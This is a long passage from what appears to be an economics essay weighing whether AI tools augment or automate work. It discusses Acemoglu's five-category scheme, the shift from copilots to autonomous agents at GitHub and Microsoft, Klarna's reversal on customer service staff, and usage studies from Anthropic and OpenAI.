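Brynjolfsson had already conceded much of this in "The Turing Trap", where he wrote that most technologies have elements of both automation and augmentation, that the outcome depends greatly on how people deploy them, and that officials probably can't sort them beforehand. He therefore proposed broad incentives that would push companies toward augmentation "on the margin", and compared them to a carbon tax. A government that taxes wages and capital equally doesn't have to decide which software helps workers, just as one that taxes carbon doesn't have to decide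 which machines are clean. He restated the position in the 2024 collection, after the Toronto critique had appeared, arguing that how much technology augments people is a choice and that current incentives skew it toward replacement.

This argument defends the policy better than it defends the underlying claim that companies automate too much. Officials can measure carbon, but proving that claim requires measuring automation. The best broad evidence Brynjolfsson offers is that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820. That shows labor becoming more valuable, but not which technologies were responsible or whether a different mix would have done better.

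*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) rejects the distinction more firmly, calling it "conceptually vague, empirically undertested". Nineteenth-century knitting frames could be said to have augmented their operators, but each frame also displaced several workers. Brynjolfsson had used Amazon's reinvention of the bookstore as an example of augmentation. Gonçalves asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, and whether its warehouse machines augment the people or the other way around.

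These examples show that the label depends on whom one counts, which is a reason to specify the group. A historian could measure both the frame operator's output and the number of knitters who lost their living. The complaint about testing is harder to answer, though Gonçalves offers no test either. Gonçalves reads Turing's imitation game as a thought experiment for answering critics of machine intelligence, and blames a social and economic system that concentrates the wealth from automation. Brynjolfsson also puts much of the blame on incentives, so the two disagree less about causes than about whether the terms "automation" and "augmentation" are useful.

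### Five categories instead of two

In 2023, Acemoglu and two other economists, David Autor and Simon Johnson, still described two paths. Their *Pro Worker AI Policy Memo* (2023) contrasted a dominant direction, which emphasized automation and surveillance, with an alternative. Three years later, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, divided technologies into five categories, mostly using examples from electrical work:

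| Category | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper replaces the old one | Up or down | Little change |
| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Down | Down |
| Expertise-leveling | A fingertip sensor lets a medical technician read blood oxygen without a lab test | Up for newcomers, possibly down for those already doing the work | Up or down |
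| New task-creating | Fiber-optic networks require electricians with new skills | Up | Up |

They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. In their account, expertise earns good pay only if it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers typically earn about $145,000 a year in the United States and school crossing guards about $40,000. Both keep people safe, but almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days.

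By this standard, a tool must do more than help people do their present work faster. An electrician with a better tool installs more cable, but if the price of installation falls faster than output rises, the electrician earns less. A tool that lets novices do expert work exposes the experts to competition. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore call only technology that creates new tasks "unambiguously pro-worker", meaning that it produces only winners.

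They illustrate the point with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. One guides an untrained person through each repair, which makes the mechanic's training worthless. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but it also helps junior mechanics compete with senior ones. The third prepares mechanics to service spacecraft, and it takes nothing from anyone because almost nobody does that work yet. They admit that this case is unusual and that the mechanics it trains may resent the next version of the tool once they are the incumbents.

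New jobs do not always qualify either. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehousing and delivery. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this closer to more work than to new work, because the skills were common or easy to learn and the pay was low. They also compare an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks with Amazon's app for directing its delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same and attribute the difference to the designers' intentions. Here they concede a good deal to the Toronto economists, because if the same software can be good or bad for workers, nobody can classify it by examining the software.

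The new scheme revises the broad case for augmentation more than it revises Acemoglu's own view, since Acemoglu and Restrepo had already contrasted automation with new tasks in 2019. Under the scheme, the call-center tool that Brynjolfsson praised would be mainly expertise-leveling, and a copilot that only speeds up a programmer would be labor-augmenting. Both would be classed as "ambiguous", so replacing agents with copilots would not by itself guarantee better pay.

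In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu and colleagues still believe that companies invest too little in pro-worker AI, but they say no authoritative estimates exist and rely on anecdotal evidence about where the effort goes. The abstract of the version Brookings published says that market failures lead to "systematic underinvestment", while the working paper's abstract says only that they "may lead to underinvestment".

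The two groups of economists disagree about ride-hailing. The Toronto economists consider it a success because it opened driving to millions of people. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that it did, but don't call it pro-worker because it made drivers' expertise common and lowered their pay. Between 2000 and 2018, the income of taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% of the average US worker's to 55%. Their number rose by about 60% according to the main text, although the counts in the notes, 289,000 and 780,000, imply 170%. Even with a 60% rise, the group's total income grew by about 31% relative to average earnings (1.6 × 55/67). The typical driver did worse while drivers as a group earned more, so the judgment depends on which of these matters.

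Gans, one of the Toronto economists, attacked the pro-worker proposal in an online essay in 2026. He finds a paradox in the definition, because expanding what workers can do usually makes expertise less scarce, and scarcity makes it valuable. Teaching everyone to read and write also removed the premium that literate people used to earn, but nobody calls universal education bad for workers. The paradox is not a strict contradiction, since demand for expertise can grow faster than supply. For example, the job title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000. But the comparison with education shows how strict the test is, because education also creates losers and would fail a test that allows only winners, however large the total gain.

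Gans also doubts that anyone can predict the effects of a particular tool. Acemoglu and colleagues return to the example of classroom software that might lead schools to hire more teachers. Gans points out that the software might instead let more people teach well, which would make it expertise-leveling. He thinks economists should first identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution. He sees no clear link between such a failure and most of the nine policies in the paper. His criticism seems fair for proposals such as building AI expertise in government, but less so for equalizing taxes on labor and capital, which addresses a specific distortion.

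### Which measures can test which claims

Measures of tasks are the easiest to collect. Researchers estimate how much of each job AI could do, or label the conversations people have with it. In the insurance office, such a measure would be 40%, whatever happens to jobs and pay. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, argue that automating one task changes the value of the others, so workers' income can rise when the remaining tasks are bottlenecks. Indices that add up the risk to each task would then overstate displacement. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Forty years ago the two did similar tasks, and computers seemed likely to make both obsolete, but the occupations fared very differently.

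Whether a use of AI counts as automation or augmentation also depends on where one task ends and the next begins. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, break production into steps that people do alone, do with AI, or leave to AI in an unbroken chain. Companies then bundle the steps into tasks and jobs. If the office's agent runs four steps in a row, a record of steps shows four automated steps, while the caseworker may see one larger task that AI helped with. Fernandez Macias (2026), in a working paper for the European Commission, writes that employers can automate work only after reducing it to predefined procedures. If so, the same task could be open to automation at one company but not at another.

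Task-level evidence can still test the difficulty claim and the reliability part of the control claim. Researchers can test both without deciding whether to call the result augmentation, but they need to know what the system did and what the person could do about it.

Evidence about workers can show whether general-purpose models help people more than specialized tools do, which is the practical version of the imitation claim. It can also show which workers gain, if researchers include people who lost their jobs or were never hired. For example, a study of only the caseworkers who remained would find that they were 67% more productive but would miss the 28% fall in employment.

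To assess the distribution claim, researchers need to look at employment, pay and labor's share of income together, because these can move in different directions. Suppose the price of a case used to equal ten hours' pay, all of which went to caseworkers, and now equals eight hours' pay, of which caseworkers receive six. If demand doubles, the office employs 20% more labor, but labor's share of its revenue falls from 100% to 75%. Researchers who counted only jobs would see a clear gain for labor.

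Testing the value claim requires several years of evidence from companies, including their profits, prices and new products, because hours saved measure only the gain from doing existing work more cheaply. Researchers can test the concentration claim without classifying anything as automation or augmentation, since it concerns ownership and decisions.

The incentive claim is the hardest to test, since counting tools can't show which mix would be best for society. But Acemoglu and colleagues describe one mechanism that researchers can look for. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because their employer depends on what they know. Managers may automate those workers' tasks even if total output falls, as long as the owners gain more from a larger share than they lose from the lower output. If this is common, companies will automate most where workers are paid unusually well for their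 skills, even when the machines are hardly more productive.

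## What companies built from 2021 to 2026

If Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu are right about incentives, companies should have drifted from tools that help workers toward tools that work without them. The products companies released, and when they released them, are a first test of that claim.

### From suggestions to assignments

The main products changed what was left for the person to do:

| Date | Product | What it did | What the person still did |
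|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | GitHub Copilot (preview) | Suggested code at the cursor | Judged each suggestion, ran the program |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Answered messages | Took every action |
| March 2023 | AutoGPT | Ran GPT-4 in a loop toward a goal | Approved commands, noticed when it was stuck |
| March 2024 | Devin | Worked on software with its own editor and browser | Assigned the task, corrected its course, reviewed the code |
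| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer use | Operated a desktop from images of the screen | Set up a safe environment, kept it away from risky tasks |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | Used websites in its own browser | Logged in, entered payment details, confirmed orders |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | Searched the web and wrote a report with citations | Framed the question, checked the sources |
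| February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Code | Edited files and ran commands on the developer's computer | Approved edits and commands, reviewed the result |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's Codex (cloud agent) | Did several programming tasks at once | Reviewed each change and decided whether to use it |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Combined Operator's browser with deep research | Approved purchases and other consequential steps |
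| January 2026 | Anthropic's Cowork | Did office work on files in a chosen folder | Chose the folder, checked the documents |
| January 2026 | OpenClaw | Ran all day on the user's own computer | Decided which accounts and files it could reach |
| September 2026 | Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots | Ran errands as personal agents | Connected accounts, decided what to delegate |

AutoGPT was the first AI agent many people saw. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released it about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user typed in a goal, and the program used GPT-4 to write a plan, search the web, save notes and choose the next step. By default, the user had to approve every command, but a "continuous mode" removed this requirement.

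AutoGPT rarely finished anything useful. It repeated searches it had already done, broke tasks into ever smaller tasks, and ran up a bill with each call to the model. Later agents use much the same basic loop, so the design was probably not the main problem. GPT-4 had no information about the tools beyond the prompt, had a small context window, and had little training in recovering from its own mistakes. People also gave AutoGPT jobs like market research, where no failing test would reveal a mistake.

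The agents of 2024 were still closer to demonstrations than dependable products. The startup Cognition marketed Devin as the first AI software engineer, though by the company's own figures it resolved only about 14% of the problems in a standard software benchmark. Anthropic warned that its computer use feature was error-prone and told developers to start with low-risk tasks.

In 2025 the leading laboratories began selling their own agents, and the user's work shifted toward saying what they wanted at the start of a task and judging the result at the end. Users still had some work to do in the middle where a mistake would cost money or expose a password, so Operator handed its browser back to them for logins and payments. Judging the result could be easy to neglect. Someone using deep research, for example, could get a report without reading any of its sources.

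Agents for programming came first, and agents for other work followed in 2026. Peter Steinberger, an independent developer, released OpenClaw as free software that takes requests through ordinary messaging apps and can start scheduled tasks by itself. By July Microsoft (2026) was offering companies an always-on personal agent built on it. Muse and Dots brought similar agents to a mass market. Fortune reported in December that Dots can browse, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through the accounts the user has connected.

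### GitHub Copilot, from completing lines to taking assignments

GitHub Copilot went through nearly all these stages under one name. Microsoft's GitHub began selling it in June 2022 as a tool that completed lines and short functions. GitHub then added chat, which reached all subscribers by the end of 2023. In October 2024 it previewed edits across several files, and in February 2025 it previewed an "agent mode" that worked inside the editor.

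Suppose the online shop's faulty discount rule appeared in three files. With completion, the developer had to find and open each file, where Copilot might suggest the fix. Chat could explain the fault, but the developer still had to apply the fix. With multi-file editing, the developer named the files and described the change once, then accepted or rejected the proposed edits. Agent mode could find the files, make the changes, run the program and try again after an error, while the developer mostly watched and approved commands.

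In May 2025 GitHub (2025) introduced a cloud agent that worked without the developer watching. A developer could assign it an issue, a written description of a bug or a wanted feature, as they would to a colleague. The agent submitted its work as a pull request, a proposed change that stays separate from the main project until somebody merges it. GitHub kept customers' existing safeguards in force, including rules that protect important branches of the code.

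The agent had been treating comments on its pull requests as instructions, so users could not discuss its work without the risk of triggering it, and they wanted some control back. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), from August 2025 the agent acted only on comments that mentioned it by name and came from someone with permission to change the project. Others could still leave feedback, but the developers in charge had the "final say".

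The next step was to let users describe a goal instead of assigning tasks one at a time. In October 2026 GitHub previewed "projects" (GitHub, 2026), in which the user also supplies material such as design sketches and meeting notes, and Copilot runs as many agents as the work needs and returns pull requests. Copilot can also operate desktop programs, for example to file an expense report, but it asks before taking control of one. A November update to VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, added a view of which agent sessions need the user's attention first (GitHub, 2026), which developers had not needed when they worked with a single copilot.

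Much of the developer's job remained. Liffen and Holleran's *Beyond code generation* (2026), a guide on GitHub's blog, states, "Writing code got faster. The work around it didn't." That work includes planning, reviewing changes and investigating faults in live systems. GitHub sells Copilot for those tasks too, so the remark is partly a sales pitch, but it also fits Brynjolfsson's point that a machine can take over a large task without taking over the whole job.

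The original completion feature is still available and is now close to a free extra. Until mid-2026, a quick question in chat and an agent session lasting hours could cost a customer the same. GitHub said it had absorbed much of the rising cost of running the models and could not keep doing so. On June 1, 2026, it began charging by the amount of text the models read and write. Chat and agents now use up paid credits. No credits are needed for completions or for "next edit" suggestions, which predict where the developer will want to make another change. Both remain unlimited on every paid plan, according to GitHub's billing documentation, and the free plan includes 2,000 completions a month.

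GitHub built its agent on top of its copilot and kept the copilot, which must be cheap to run and useful enough to be worth keeping. TechSpot's *Satya Nadella argues that Microsoft's AI bet is paying off* reported that GitHub Copilot had 4.7 million paying subscribers in early 2026, up 75% in a year. Microsoft counted 50 million users in July, presumably including people on the free plan. Neither figure separates completion from agents, and the price list doesn't show how often developers still use completion. Agents clearly matter by now, since they started 40% of pull requests on GitHub, according to Constantin (2026) in *GitHub Universe*.

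### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft's other main copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot, started out less autonomous and had a much larger potential market. It went on sale to large companies in November 2023 at $30 per person per month. It drafted documents, summarized meetings and answered questions about a company's files, and the office worker decided what to do with the result.

Microsoft published no seat count for Microsoft 365 Copilot for more than two years. Its first count, in January 2026, was 15 million paid seats, or 3.3% of its 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 subscribers (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). The count passed 20 million in April, according to CIO Dive, and 30 million in July. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) gives a total of 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats for October, of which 30 million is about 6.4%.

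Doubling in six months is fast growth, and some customers are very large. England's National Health Service is rolling out Copilot to 505,000 staff. But employers buy the seats, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm, found that many were paying $18 to $24 a month, 20% to 40% below the list price.

In the latest figures, from October 2026, Microsoft reported that daily users had risen nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. It gave neither a new count of users nor the number they had risen from (Millward 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

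These seats are not good evidence that copilots lasted, because the product did not stay a copilot. In April 2026, Microsoft made agent mode the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, so that Copilot could carry out several steps in a document, according to TechCrunch's *Microsoft says it has over 20M paid Copilot users*. In June it released a mode for longer tasks, also called Cowork, to all customers. It then introduced "Autopilots", which it describes as autonomous and long-running. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in July that Copilot was evolving "from chat to Cowork to Autopilots". A paid seat might now belong to someone who only summarizes meetings or to someone who hands over whole projects.

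In July, Microsoft still reported Office subscriptions in a segment called "Productivity and Business Processes". In October, its *FY27 Q1* results put them in one called "Agents and Infra", which had quarterly revenue of $76.8 billion. Most of that probably came from ordinary cloud computing and Office subscriptions, so the name is better evidence of how Microsoft wants investors to see the company than of what customers are buying.

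### Klarna and the return of human staff

Some companies did the opposite, or appeared to. The best-known is Klarna, a Swedish payments company that introduced a customer service chatbot in February 2024. Klarna said the chatbot handled two-thirds of its customer service conversations in the first month and did the work of 700 people. The company also stopped hiring, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said AI could already do all the jobs people do.

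Accounts of the cuts differ. Gizmodo reports a fall from 3,800 employees to 2,000, which Siemiatkowski attributed to "natural attrition", while Customer Experience Dive writes that the company laid people off. Klarna's prospectus for its stock market listing gives about 5,500 employees at the end of 2022 and 3,400 at the end of 2024. The figure of 2,000 was more likely a target than an actual headcount.

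In May 2025 Siemiatkowski announced that Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again. He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality". He wanted every customer to be able to reach a human.

Klarna had changed less than the headlines suggested, though many commentators took its move as a defeat for automation. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "very much still AI-first" and would still not replace employees who left, with an exception for freelance customer service staff. Klarna also kept the chatbot, which it said in November 2025 was doing the work of 853 people, more than before the supposed retreat.

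The new jobs also differed from the old ones. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna was testing an "Uber-type of setup" in which people log in and work remotely, and hoped it would eventually replace a few thousand outsourced workers. Customers got a better chance of reaching a person, but it is much less clear that the workers got more bargaining power, which is what Brynjolfsson would look for.

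Klarna divided its conversations, leaving most to the chatbot and some to people. It also did not switch to copilots, which would suggest replies to a human worker in every conversation, like the call-center tool that the economists disagreed about. Klarna's experience gives limited support to the difficulty claim, because the chatbot could handle a large share of the conversations but not the whole service at a quality that Klarna would accept.

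Commonwealth Bank of Australia backed down more completely, though on a smaller scale. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a voice bot had reduced the number of calls, but the workers' union said that calls were increasing. The bank reversed the decision in August and admitted that its assessment had been inadequate.

In both cases, managers found it easier to measure the saving than the loss of quality. Brynjolfsson had predicted something similar, arguing that managers favor replacement because it involves a task they already understand. But both companies noticed the problem and changed course without any new tax or regulation, so the market corrected at least part of the error.

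### Why companies turned to agents

Improvements in models best explain the timing. AutoGPT and Claude Code ran broadly the same kind of loop two years apart, but only Claude Code became a widely used product. Because errors compound across steps, a fairly modest improvement in a model can make an agent reliable enough that people will pay for it. For an agent that cannot repair its mistakes, raising the success rate on each step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of finishing a 20-step job from about 36% to 82%.

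The tax advantages that Brynjolfsson criticized can't explain why companies built agents when they did, because those advantages existed throughout the period. In July 2025 Congress made it cheaper for American companies to invest in equipment and research, but Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's agent were already out.

Better models only partly explain why companies built agents. Laboratories chose to train models on long tasks with tools because they already wanted agents. They could have put more of that effort into models that are good at explaining a decision or noticing when a colleague is confused.

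Code is easy to check, which helps explain why agents came to programming first. GitHub's agent could run a project's tests before involving a person, while Klarna had no equivalent test for whether a chatbot had treated a customer well. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expects office customers to adopt pay-per-use pricing more slowly than programmers did. That fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that programmers built these tools and started with their own work. Neither explanation accounts for Muse and Dots, since no automatic test can detect that an agent has bought the wrong present.

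Customers clearly wanted some of what companies built. Millward reports that the credits customers spent on GitHub's agents more than doubled in the quarter to September 2026. This is stronger evidence of demand than a seat count, because customers pay for each use and can stop. The figures for Office are weaker evidence, because Microsoft had made agent mode the default and people often use whatever mode is already on.

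But demand and distorted incentives are compatible explanations. A manager who buys an agent because payroll taxes make staff expensive is also a customer. Individual developers made AutoGPT and OpenClaw and gave them away, and many of the people who tried them had no payroll to cut. They wanted to hand over chores, so some demand for autonomy would evidently exist under any tax system.

Siddarth and colleagues would point to the laboratories' stated goals. OpenAI wrote "highly autonomous systems" into its charter in 2018, long before it had such a product. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. The products followed the plan closely enough that an explanation of them should include it.

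However, stated aims don't predict behavior very well across companies. Microsoft and OpenAI described different ideals but ended up selling similar things. In the July 2026 speech in which he presented Autopilots, Nadella said Microsoft's first goal was "ensuring AI empowers every person, amplifying their agency and ambition", which Shneiderman could have written.

Competition may have led some companies to build autonomous agents even though they did not share a few laboratories' strong belief in autonomy. LeMagIT's *GitHub Copilot s’insère plus profondément dans la chaîne de livraison logicielle* (2026) describes GitHub's latest agent features as partly a necessary effort to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The launches of May 2025 are poor evidence of copying. Although Codex came out a few days before GitHub's agent, Neowin's *Microsoft takes on OpenAI Codex with the new GitHub Copilot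 coding agent* (2025) notes that GitHub had already shown an early version, Project Padawan, that year.

GitHub's losses offer a rough test of whether companies pursue autonomy out of vision or for profit. Siddarth and colleagues' account implies that companies will pursue it even where it loses money. GitHub absorbed the cost of long agent sessions for a while, then raised the price of heavy use. That looks more like an ordinary company subsidizing a new product until customers depend on it, though a company committed to autonomy might do the same if it ran short of money.

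The new pricing creates an incentive that the economists did not stress. If a company pays Microsoft $30 a month for each of 1,000 employees and then replaces 200 of them with agents, Microsoft loses $6,000 a month under seat pricing. It can more than make up the loss by also charging for what the agents do. Nadella told investors that charging for consumption ties spending "directly to the value these agents deliver". Charging by use instead of by seat means that a seller gains when agents do more of the work rather than when its customers employ more people. Pay-per-use pricing arrived in 2026, too late to have caused the turn toward agents, but it gives Microsoft a reason to keep developing them.

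All this fits the general direction of the incentive claim, but it counts against any version in which companies don't build tools for workers. Microsoft sold 30 million seats of a product that began as a copilot, apparently without any special subsidy, and GitHub still gives its subscribers unlimited completions.

Product launches don't show whether companies invested too much in autonomy. That depends on facts such as what the replaced workers' time is worth elsewhere. In the earlier example, a machine that costs $25 an hour replaces a worker who costs $30, and society loses because the worker's time is worth only $20 an hour elsewhere. If it were worth $28, society would gain $3 an hour. In both cases, the company saves $5 an hour and the seller of the machine receives the same revenue.

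## What usage records show about delegation

The companies that run the models have records of what people ask for and what the model does in reply, so they can show how people use these products, which sales figures can't. Anthropic has published studies of its records since February 2025, and OpenAI published a large one in June 2026. Each company has records only of its own customers, and both have a commercial interest because they sell agents, but outsiders rarely get such a direct view of how much work people hand over.

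### Five labels for a conversation

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use its model, Claude. A language model reads each sampled conversation and labels the way the user worked with Claude. Two of the five labels count as automation and three as augmentation. A developer with the shop's faulty discount rule might have any of these conversations:

| Label | Counts as | What the developer does |
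|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Tells Claude to correct the rule and takes the result |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Tells Claude to correct the rule, then to fix what the correction broke |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Works out the correction together with Claude |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks why "or" gives every member the discount |
| Validation | Augmentation | Writes the correction and asks Claude to check it |

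A feedback loop differs only slightly from task iteration. If a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, Anthropic counts that as a feedback loop, and so as automation. If the user also suggested a sentence or two, the same conversation might count as task iteration, and so as augmentation. Small changes in the totals could therefore reflect how people phrase their requests.

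Automation in this sense is also different from autonomy, which Anthropic rates separately on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Anthropic's example of a directive is "Translate this document", yet translations score among the lowest for autonomy because the original text largely determines the answer. Websites and games score high because Claude has to choose among many possible designs.

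Because the labels describe conversations and not jobs, the index can't test the distribution claim.

### Chat moved toward delegation and partly back

In the first report, 57% of conversations counted as augmentation and 43% as automation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). A year later, Anthropic (2026) gave the figures for the same period as 56% and 41%. The original pair adds up to 100%, so the first report probably left out conversations that fit neither category. The later series for Claude's chat product runs as follows, with the August totals worked out from the changes that Anthropic reported:

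| Data from | Augmentation | Automation | Directive use alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Automation led for the first time in the August data, which Anthropic published in September 2025. Augmentation was ahead again by November, and its share rose slightly further in February 2026.

The rise in directive use overstates how much people changed. Directive use grew by 12 percentage points between January and August, while automation as a whole grew by only 8, so feedback loops must have fallen from about 14% of conversations to about 10%. Some users had probably been delegating all along and no longer needed to send corrections. A better model would have that effect, because a conversation counts as directive use instead of a feedback loop when the first answer is good enough.

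Anthropic suggested that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to collaborate more in November. People may also have moved the work they delegate most to other tools. Suppose 45 of 100 chats are automated, and 20 of those 45 move to a coding agent. The automated share of chats falls to 25 of 80, or 31%, even though people delegate as much as before. Some coding did leave chat. Computer and mathematical tasks fell from 40% of chat conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November. But augmentation rose across many kinds of work that autumn, so the loss of coding work can't fully explain the change.

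Between November and February, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, as more casual users signed up and asked about things like sports and home maintenance. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because many students were on vacation.

In the February data, Anthropic found that users who had signed up at least six months earlier gave fewer directives and iterated more than newer users did. Their conversations also succeeded more often, by 3 to 5 percentage points depending on which other factors Anthropic controlled for. This modestly supports the critics' view that people get more from working with a machine than from handing work to it. However, users who were disappointed had already left, and experienced users may well use a different product when they want to delegate a long job.

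### The same work in a different product

Businesses also use Claude through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. Anthropic (2025) added this traffic to the index in September 2025. Most of it is automated, as expected when programs send the requests. In November 2025, office and administrative tasks made up 13% of the traffic, 3 percentage points more than in August. Between November and February, the shares for sales outreach and automated trading at least doubled. Sales outreach includes finding potential customers and drafting emails to them.

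Automation's share of API traffic nevertheless fell sharply in February, which may be partly due to how Anthropic counts tasks. Claude Code, its coding agent, had come to account for much of the traffic. It splits a job into many small calls, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks in its index. A classifier given only one call may not detect that a developer delegated the whole job.

In early 2025, Anthropic compared Claude Code with chat in a study of 500,000 coding interactions. According to the summary quoted in beSpacific's *Anthropic Economic Index*, 79% of conversations in Claude Code counted as automation, against 49% in chat. Both groups were writing software, so the gap can't come from comparing programmers with people who use chat for other tasks.

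With a gap that large, total delegation can grow without any change in how people use either product. If the automated share is 45% in chat and 79% among agents, and agents handle 10% of all sessions, the total is 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 79%, or about 48%. If agents handle half of all sessions, the total is 62%. The two percentages come from different studies, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a steady figure for chat is poor evidence that delegation has stopped growing.

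In the June 2026 edition of the index, Claude's autonomy across all conversations was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The index attributed about a third of the difference to people making different things in Claude Code, and the rest to people delegating more of the same tasks. When people wrote blog posts, the median conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

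A gap of 0.37 is less than a tenth of the scale's range. It would probably have been larger if Anthropic had compared Claude Code with chat alone, because Cowork is an agent too. The contrast between 13 rounds and one prompt, however, may exaggerate the difference in human effort, because a single prompt can contain a detailed brief and each of the 13 rounds can be only a few words long.

Better models explain only part of the gap. Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model, served 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of other sessions. But when Anthropic compared only sessions that used the cheaper Sonnet models, Claude Code sessions still scored 0.26 points higher on autonomy. This supports Feng and colleagues' argument that designers help determine how autonomous an agent is. Users do too, since people who want to hand over a task are more likely to open Claude Code.

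People stayed involved in the most valuable work, at least outside Claude Code. Anthropic matched work conversations in chat and Cowork to the occupations that usually involve such tasks. For better-paid occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much text per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic thinks this looks more like augmentation than displacement. That's plausible, but users may also have taken more turns because Claude made more mistakes on harder work and they had to correct them.

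### People plan and Claude Code executes

Users can still make some of the decisions when the share of automation is high. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or to the user. Planning decisions are about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, while execution decisions are about things such as which files to change and which commands to run.

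On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. At the shop, the developer might decide that members should get the discount only above $50 and that existing orders should stay as they are. Claude would decide where to make the change and how to test it.

These percentages don't show who made most of the decisions overall. If a session contained 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, the developer would make 7 of the planning decisions and 8 of the execution decisions, or 30% of the total. Those 15 might still matter more than the other 35, which a count can't show. A user who approved a plan without thinking could also look much like one who studied it.

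A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took about ten actions per prompt. The average fell to about eight when users kept control of execution and rose to about 16 when they left both planning and execution to Claude. It exceeded 100 in about 2% of sessions, so very long unsupervised runs were unusual.

Users who understood the problem got more work out of each instruction. Claude took about five actions per prompt for people it rated as novices at the task and 12 for those it rated as experts. A session counted as a "verified success" if a classifier judged it successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%.

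Knowing how to program mattered much less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. An accountant who knows how the accounts should reconcile can apparently direct an agent nearly as well as a programmer can. In Acemoglu and colleagues' terms, the agent levels programming expertise but keeps subject expertise valuable. But part of the measured effect of subject expertise may come from the method, because Claude rates expertise by reading the prompts. A clear, precise prompt makes its writer look like an expert and also helps the agent succeed.

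The study covers only interactive sessions. Companies also run Claude Code inside automated systems, where nobody makes decisions along the way. Anthropic says this use makes up a substantial share of activity, so people's share of decisions across all Claude Code work is probably lower than in the sessions studied.

Over the seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% of Claude Code sessions to 19%, while writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to about 20%. The average estimated value of a session, which Anthropic based on freelance marketplace prices for similar work, rose by 27%.

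### OpenAI's customers and its staff

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent, in three groups. They measured how many people used it and how much of the text that OpenAI's models produced, counted in tokens, came from Codex instead of ChatGPT. In June 2026 the results were:

| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output |
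|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People at client organizations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

Delegation looks much more common when measured by text than by number of users. Among people with personal accounts, who overwhelmingly used the chat assistant, fewer than one in a hundred used Codex, but they produced a sixth of the output text through it. The average Codex user must therefore have generated at least 20 times as much text as the average person who only chatted. Agents write a great deal as they work, including commands and discarded attempts, so the amount of text overstates how much useful work they do.

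The choice of product is also an imperfect sign of delegation. About 40% of Codex turns used no outside tool, while 22% of ChatGPT turns used one.

Codex users mostly used it to get work done. Johnston and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Chatterji and colleagues, which found that nearly half of ChatGPT messages were "asking" for information or advice. Codex users also began to hand over larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of sampled individual users made at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. One such request in a month was enough to count, so the typical request could still be small.

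Few outside users managed teams of agents. In one week in June, about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at the same time. The share was only 10.7% among OpenAI's staff, 28.6% of whom ran five or more agents at once at some point that week.

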